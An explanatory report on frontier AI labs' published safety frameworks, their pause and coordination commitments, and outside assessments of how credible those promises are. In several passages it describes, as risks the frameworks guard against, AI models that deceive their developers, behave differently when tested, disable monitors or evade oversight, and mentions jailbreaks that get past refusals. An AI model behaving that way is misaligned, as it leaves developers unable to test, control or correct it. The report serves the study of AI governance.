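# Frontier AI labs' safety plans and the credibility of their promises to coordinate with governments

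## What a safety plan is and what makes a promise believable

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five have published a safety framework, which is a plan for how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a plan. Most of what the plans contain is voluntary. In 2026 several labs also said that they would slow down if their rivals and governments acted with them, so a good deal now depends on how reliable the labs' promises are.

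The plans deal mainly with catastrophes, and most name the same dangers. A model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on a scale that today takes a skilled team. It might also automate AI research, so that models improve faster than anyone can check them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks these three areas. The plans are less consistent in covering loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Korean firm Naver cover it in some form, while Meta's plan covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

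### From test to decision

Nearly every plan uses a conditional rule, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the rule's appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can agree to it alongside people who think such models will never arrive. The skeptics think it will require little more than some testing.

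Suppose a fictional lab is planning a model called Heron. Before training it, the lab writes down a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a threshold for weapons based on how much a model could help someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

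Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making the weapon, so the lab uses substitutes. It starts with easier tests, such as written questions in virology, on which Heron beats non-specialists who have a search engine. The lab then recruits forty volunteers with no laboratory experience and sets them a task with a harmless microbe. Nine of the twenty who have Heron's help finish, compared with two of the twenty who work without it. The testers use a version of Heron that no longer refuses dangerous requests, because a determined user might find a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusals.

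As far as anyone knows, Heron has still not crossed the threshold. But the lab has set an alarm some way below it, partly because models often become more capable after release, when people find better ways of using them. Google DeepMind calls such an alarm an "alert threshold". Heron has set it off, and the lab can no longer rule the danger out. Most real cases look like this. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out danger. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

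The lab now applies safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters requests and answers, and monitors accounts. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who stole them could train the refusals away. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get weapons advice out of Heron. Afterward, somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same order, from identifying a risk to formally accepting what remains of it.

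If the red team keeps getting past the safeguards, the lab must hold Heron back, but the plans differ on how. The milder response is to withhold the model from the public, and the stronger one is to stop training. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready is called a pause commitment. Anthropic made one and later withdrew it. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve plans and conditions for halting development in eight. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safeguards against misuse are a condition of external release only. A lab with that rule could go on using Heron internally and training its successor, provided it judged the weights secure enough.

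### Five tests of a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. A commitment is credible if the other side believes that the promiser will keep it. The paper is about how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but the definition also applies to companies. The paper also notes a stricter standard from game theory, under which keeping the promise must be the rational choice when the time comes. A lab may sincerely intend to follow its plan but no longer find it rational to do so three years later, when it has a finished model and a rival is about to release one.

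Whether a lab's promise is believable depends on precise wording, a trigger that outsiders can observe, independent checks, consequences for breaking it, and limits on the company's right to rewrite it.

Vague wording is the easiest fault to spot. In the plan that METR quotes, xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A reader given the results could tell whether the company had kept that promise. NVIDIA wrote of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show a breach. A precise limit can still be lenient, as when xAI set the maximum rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK at one in two.

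A precise trigger is of limited use if only the company can tell whether it has been met. To judge whether its models are close to automating AI research, Google DeepMind may draw on internal information about how much they already speed up its own work. This is sensible, but outsiders can't see that information. A company may also change its triggers. If a Google DeepMind model sets off an alert and the company decides that the real threshold is still distant, its response may include updating the alert. This is reasonable, since an alert that always goes off is useless. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the worry about moving triggers. It considers triggers that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers. Models have since met them or come close, and the post concludes that companies should now pause. No lab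 had made those promises, but the example suggests how easily people get used to a danger that they once thought would call for a halt.

Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own plans remain limited, and that no standardized external audits exist. Labs do invite outsiders in, but on terms the labs choose. OpenAI's 2025 plan provides for independent testing "when available and feasible". Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover procedure rather than outcomes, so it could establish that the company held the required meetings but not that the model was safe.

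Cost is the test on which political scientists have most to offer. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied their work to AI in a 2023 brief on costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something, in politics, reputation or money, if it backs down. The brief uses four categories that Patell and Guest trace to Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

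- Tying hands means making a promise that costs nothing unless the promiser breaks it. CSET's examples include public commitments to test models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender bears from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time through its own conduct. One example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

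A published safety plan mostly ties a lab's hands, by exposing it to a penalty if it breaks its promise. Withholding a finished model is closer to a sunk cost, because the lab gives up the revenue whether or not anyone believes it. That makes it better evidence of what the company is like, but it does little to change what the company will want to do next time. Patell and Guest raise a further difficulty, which they call the power shift problem. If AI makes its owner vastly richer or stronger, a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial when the owner is tempted to break its promise. Companies' record so far is mixed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research on earlier voluntary pledges that found companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the one of the two that matters for catastrophic misuse.

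Finally, all twelve plans provide for their own revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onward. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page shows four versions in just under two years. Some of this is healthy, because labs need to be able to correct bad tests, and the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends treating the whole field as "experimenting and prototyping". But a promise that a lab can cancel alone is close to a statement of its current intentions, which may change if the people in charge leave or come to want different things. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The rules for revision therefore deserve as much attention as the thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its board to approve changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company had to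 publish them before they took effect. Microsoft required a review by one of its own officers. Neither company needed the consent of anyone outside its own governance.

### Unilateral and conditional commitments

A company can make a unilateral commitment, which binds it whatever others do, or a conditional one, which binds it only if others act too. Labs have a serious argument for conditional commitments, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Google DeepMind makes the related point in its framework that some safeguards do much less good for society unless every developer of comparable models adopts them.

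The Carnegie Endowment primer offers a compromise called an "escape clause". A company makes its promise now, but may drop it if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The company is bound until it can point to a particular rival that meets this condition. If it instead promises to slow down only once everyone agrees, it isn't bound yet, and it can avoid ever being bound by finding each proposed agreement inadequate.

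Either way, the promise now has a second trigger, which depends on what others do and has to pass the same tests as the first. Someone must decide which rivals count and how close they must be. If the trigger is government action, someone must say whether a statement of principles is enough or a treaty with inspections is required. A lab that leaves these questions open has promised rather little.

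### A two-lab example

In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that employees of several labs said none of the labs could risk slowing down alone. A small example shows why that might be so. The numbers are invented and represent how much each lab values an outcome.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
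| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got if both had held back.

A conditional promise does not solve this by itself. It protects A from getting 0, because A promises to hold back only if B does. But if B does hold back, A still gets 4 by breaking its promise and only 3 by keeping it.

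Now add a penalty F for racing, which a lab pays only if someone detects it, with probability q. The expected penalty is qF, so racing brings 4 − qF against a rival that holds back and 1 − qF against one that races. Holding back is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − qF, and in the second if 0 > 1 − qF. Both come to the same condition:

qF > 1

With an even chance of detection (q = 0.5), the penalty F must exceed 2. If inspectors would catch only one violation in ten, F must exceed 10, and if nobody is checking, no penalty is large enough. The penalty must also apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A holds back, B races, and A gets its worst outcome. American companies and officials make much the same argument against slowing down unless China does too.

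Among other things, the example leaves out that labs deal with each other more than once. If a betrayal ended cooperation for good, a lab that raced would gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later round. It would be better off holding back, even without a fine, as long as each round counts for more than a third as much as the one before it. Reputation can also add informally to F if customers, staff or regulators are willing to punish a broken promise. But repeated dealings deter only those who expect to need the other side again, so they might fail in the case that worries people most, where one lab's models begin to build better models (recursive self-improvement) and its lead becomes permanent.

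Coordination gets harder as the number of labs grows. If each of twelve labs had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would keep theirs would be only about 28%. The Carnegie Endowment primer also predicts that any given capability will become cheaper to build, which would bring in new developers who have made no promises.

The other omission is a disaster that harms everyone, including the lab that races. Suppose the expected damage to each lab is 1.5 if one races and 2 if both do. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together, so a lab that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, racing too is still slightly better than holding back (−1 against −1.5). A lab that sees its position this way can sincerely offer to slow down if others do, and it most needs a reliable way to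 check whether they have.

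## The first pledges, 2018 to 2024

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions.

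OpenAI's promise to stop is conditional on another project being ahead. That project would owe nothing in return, unlike in an offer to slow down if others do. In the two-lab example above, a lab that holds back alone gets 0, so no lab with those payoffs would make such a promise. It makes more sense for a lab that cares more about how AGI turns out than about who builds it. OpenAI claimed to be such a lab, and wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

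OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that it would typically step aside once the rival had a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years. Many later promises have neither a number nor a deadline. Still, nobody can measure the chance that a rival will build AGI by a given date. If the rival's staff put it at 60% and OpenAI's staff put it at 40%, the Charter offers no way to settle the disagreement. OpenAI would also judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious. It also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, and if it stayed ahead of its rivals, it would never have to step aside.

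Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. OpenAI was a nonprofit research organization in 2018 and launched its commercial subsidiary a year later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit ended up with a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan. That values the whole company at around $500 billion, and most of the other owners presumably did not invest to help a competitor.

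OpenAI's restructuring gave the clause some official backing. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object if several conditions were met, including that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). A lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". California's version is narrower. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of changes to the Charter. Not For Private Gain welcomed the outcome as a renewed commitment, but pointed out that the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

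In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without the clause. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, and its agreements with the two states still refer to it. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the company would no longer step aside. In the new statement, Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This has one advantage over the old clause, since it could apply when no rival is clearly ahead. But it is a prediction that does not specify what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI would decide when one had begun.

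Altman justifies changing the principles by saying that the future is very unpredictable and the company must be able to update its views. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing, and now calls that worry misplaced. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not explain why this clause was missing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the clause and what it had done to prepare to carry it out. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked it.

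### The 2023 call for an international inspector

In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for international oversight of superintelligence, meaning AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project for the developers to join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year".

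They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy their models. Tracking the use of computing power and energy might make this workable.

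The proposal has much of what a conditional promise needs, including inspectors and a trigger that outsiders could observe, but it makes no promise. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about what governments and companies could do. They came closest to committing OpenAI when they suggested that companies could voluntarily begin with some of what such an agency might one day require. They gave neither a yearly rate nor a way to measure it, and without an agreed measure of capability, each lab could conclude that it was within the limit.

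Skeptics of such proposals often suspect regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape rules to serve their own interests. OpenAI's leaders partly addressed this concern in advance by asking governments to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold from licenses and audits, so the burden would have fallen on OpenAI and its closest rivals. However, limiting everyone's rate of progress would also make it harder to overtake the lab that was ahead when the limit began, which in May 2023 was probably OpenAI.

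They did not propose stopping altogether. They argued that superintelligence had enormous benefits, that the cost of building it was falling every year, and that more and more developers were trying. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The argument is serious, but it also counts to some extent against their own proposal. An agency would need much of the same surveillance to enforce a yearly limit, although developers would have less reason to evade a limit than a ban.

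### The White House commitments

Two months later, in July 2023, OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, together with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward people who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments did not require a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. The July version also covered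 only models more powerful than any then released.

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out from public documents. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Evidence had to come from what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

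Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. It seems hard to hold a company to "empowering trust and safety teams" when two people who have studied the phrase closely may disagree about whether the company has done it.

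OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the promises changed behavior, since those companies may have planned to do much of what they promised anyway.

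The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because many of them do not make audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Nvidia and Meta, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67% each. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway.

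A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. They also have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, so the result for weight security, the worst in the study, is also one of the least certain. But at least one company met each indicator in that category, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

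Other features of the method made high scores easier. The researchers gave credit for fairly modest steps. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All indicators also count equally, and seven cover public reporting while only three cover the security of weights, so a company can do well overall while showing almost nothing about how it protects its weights. OpenAI's 83% is best read as the share of a checklist for which it had published evidence.

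Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a report on their progress, for example after six months. Both suggestions would be easy to adopt, and they apply equally to the White House accord of September 2026.

### Seoul and the promise not to build

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the resulting declaration, which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe as the first major international declaration on AI safety to win both countries' support. Four major developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer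 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Unlike most of the White House commitments, this promise involved a government body that would know whether the companies had kept it, which may be why the shortfall came to light within six months.

At the next summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a much stronger pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. In the UK government's announcement, which the Longterm Wiki summarizes, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

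Sixteen companies made unilateral commitments to pause, and none reserved the right to continue if a rival did. On paper, these were stronger promises than most of those the labs offered in 2026, when they made slowing down conditional on what other labs and governments did.

Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. Suppose two labs build equally dangerous models. The first lab's threshold is helping a novice to make a known pathogen, and the second's is helping an expert to design a new one. The first lab may have to stop while the second releases its model, without either breaking its promise. A lab also faces no penalty for breaking its own rules.

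Outsiders can at least check who has published a framework. By February 2025, the deadline for publishing, more organizations had joined, bringing the total to twenty. By late 2025 twelve of them had published one, the same twelve whose plans METR compared. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues also counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025, which gives no sign that any of the eight had published one.

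Some of the eight companies without a published framework have a partial excuse, since they do not build models near the frontier and might never come close to a sensible threshold. That excuse is weaker for Zhipu and MiniMax, which are among China's leading developers. Publishing a framework does not by itself fulfil the promise either. Only eight of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting development. All twenty companies had promised not to build a model whose risks they could not control, but fewer than half had put in writing when they would stop building.

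### The Chinese companies

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the signatories listed at the time in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, but Chinese firms have since made promises at home. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterward, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The 2025 version added a pledge to strengthen assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse.

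These promises resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones because they are mainly about testing and repair. They are also hard to check. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, wrote the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks in areas such as cyberattack, biology and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory intended the framework as a model for other developers, but it doesn't bind any company.

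Chinese companies faced legal requirements in 2024 that their American rivals did not. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mainly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes, and they recommend that China make safety frameworks compulsory. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such frameworks since 1 January 2026.

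## What the published plans say and how outsiders grade them

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI rewrote their safety frameworks between April and June 2026. The three plans have the same basic structure, but they differ in how much an outsider could check and whether it is clear who makes the decisions.

### Google DeepMind

The April version of Google DeepMind's plan has two tiers of capability threshold. "Critical" levels mark where a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. "Tracked" levels, which are new, do the same for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Other critical levels cover cyberattack, manipulation and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the tracked level for loss of control once it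 understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out that it will undermine human control.

One of the two kinds of safeguard that a critical level calls for is security for the model's weights, which the company grades on a scale developed by the think tank RAND. The plan calls for level 2 at the misuse thresholds, plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It calls for level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. The company adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 for such models, which makes the strictest safeguard in the plan close to a conditional commitment.

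The other safeguards govern how people use the model, and include refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. The company must also write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get approval before release from "the appropriate governance function", which the plan does not identify. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at the research center GovAI complains that readers cannot tell who may block a release or what happens when people inside the company disagree. The reviewer still judges the update a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the tighter security.

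Google DeepMind may also take its rivals into account. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, the company can treat the added risk from its own release as low. It can also count its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

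### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, starts with catastrophes and works backward to abilities. Experts describe how a catastrophe might happen, such as a small group with little skill making a known biological weapon. Testers then judge whether a model would "substantially contribute" to it. Meta assigns the model to one of three levels: critical, high, or moderate and lower. It may deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For a critical model, it also places conditions on further development.

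Meta's Chief AI Officer must approve deployment and supervises a Director of Alignment and Risk. Naming the posts makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But the director, who is the main safety official, reports to an executive whose job presumably includes releasing models.

Meta's new plan covers loss of control, which the old one left out. The company asks whether it could still test a model properly before deployment and monitor it afterward. Warning signs include a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently, or one that can disable its monitors. Meta also promises a report with each major release and says it will give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally "as appropriate".

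### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI still publishes its framework as xAI. The previous version, xAI (2025), set the two numerical limits described earlier. One was on answers to restricted questions, a measure of how well the safeguards work. The other was on dishonesty in the MASK test, which compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about a still earlier version with the same dishonesty limit, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The post's author later wrote that xAI had not replied.

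The December plan also allowed for exceptions, because xAI thought it "conceivable" that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. xAI gave the example of a model with dangerous cyber abilities that might help trusted defenders more than attackers.

xAI (2026), in force since 30 June, contains neither number. The new plan covers weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, following the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. xAI promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks "acceptable". It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no values for any of them, and it does not name who makes the judgment. It also dropped the list of four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills that it had used in December.

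The new condition's one improvement on the December limits is that it covers development as well as deployment, so on paper xAI has committed to pausing. But an outsider who obtained xAI's test results would now have no published limit to compare them with.

The two versions also show why companies want to be able to revise their plans. In December, xAI relied on simple refusals to prevent cyberattacks because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it had added filters and monitoring.

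### What became of the promises to stop

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. That was never a firm promise to pause, since the company could always choose the extra tests. The next version, Google DeepMind (2025), said only that the response might involve a hold. In the September 2025 version, the section on responses no longer mentioned a hold, and the 2026 version has not brought it back. A reader can still infer a hold, because a model with critical abilities qualifies for further development only if its weights are secure enough.

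In February 2025, Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in a table of responses. The 2026 sentence is nearly identical but omits "stop development and". The table's heading for critical models also changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its heading for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

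The rule itself has changed less than the headings, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. Meta still writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if it has finished its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. Some triggers have also become more sensitive. In 2025 a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, whereas now it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. One cyber scenario used to involve breaking into a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, and now the network needs only the security typical of its kind. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new plan "significantly updated and more rigorous", and in these respects it is. However, Meta now describes the condition for continuing in two ways. One requires safeguards to bring the risk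 down to moderate, while the other requires only that the risk be "within acceptable levels", so the company could choose the easier one.

Suppose the red team is still getting weapons advice out of Heron, the fictional model from earlier. Google DeepMind could keep training it as long as security was adequate. Meta would have to stop work on it if it rated the model critical, but only withhold it from release if it rated the model high. xAI would have to stop everything if it found the risk unacceptable, but nothing in its plan would require it to reach that conclusion.

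### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve plans that companies had published by late 2025. They did the work for SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, and finished before the 2026 revisions. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every criterion, they gave each plan a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

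Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the plan | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
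| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The typical company scores about equally badly in all four areas, but the scores a company could reach by combining the best practices of all twelve vary much more. Governance has the largest gap between the typical and combined scores, at 55 percentage points. A company could close much of that gap without any new science, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to set up independent oversight. Analyzing AI risks is harder, and even the combined best practices score only 39%.

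One of Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria was having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly, and the other eight companies scored zero. Google DeepMind has since added a governance section, where it writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". That probably wouldn't score much on this criterion, since it doesn't name a single officer.

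Vague wording lowers scores even more on risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept. No company reached 25%. A good answer would combine a probability with a severity. As a hypothetical example, a lab might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack killing more than a thousand people. The labs instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". If a model turns out more dangerous than expected, a company with no stated limit can decide that the risk is acceptable without clearly breaking a promise.

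The companies have a reasonable defense. In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough for definitive numbers on how much a model helps an attacker. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about the subjective judgment involved. A limit of 1 in 10,000 means little if the company's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But this doesn't explain why so many plans leave it unclear who has the final say, or why most companies, as Stelling and colleagues found, use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause. Companies may also have a legal reason to be vague, because California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which makes every precise promise a risk.

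Stelling and colleagues write that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from decades of accidents. But the researchers argue that AI companies can't rely on learning that way, because some possible disasters would be global or irreversible. They also acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment, that it records whether a commitment is present and not how good it is, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their criteria are themselves a proposal, from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing plans, and for noticing when a company has weakened one, than for measuring how much risk a company manages. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of the risk. Stelling and colleagues found several cases where a company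 had weakened its plan, often without a published explanation.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Only four of the index's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover user privacy, watermarks, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six areas against an absolute standard, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The reviewers included Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

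| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
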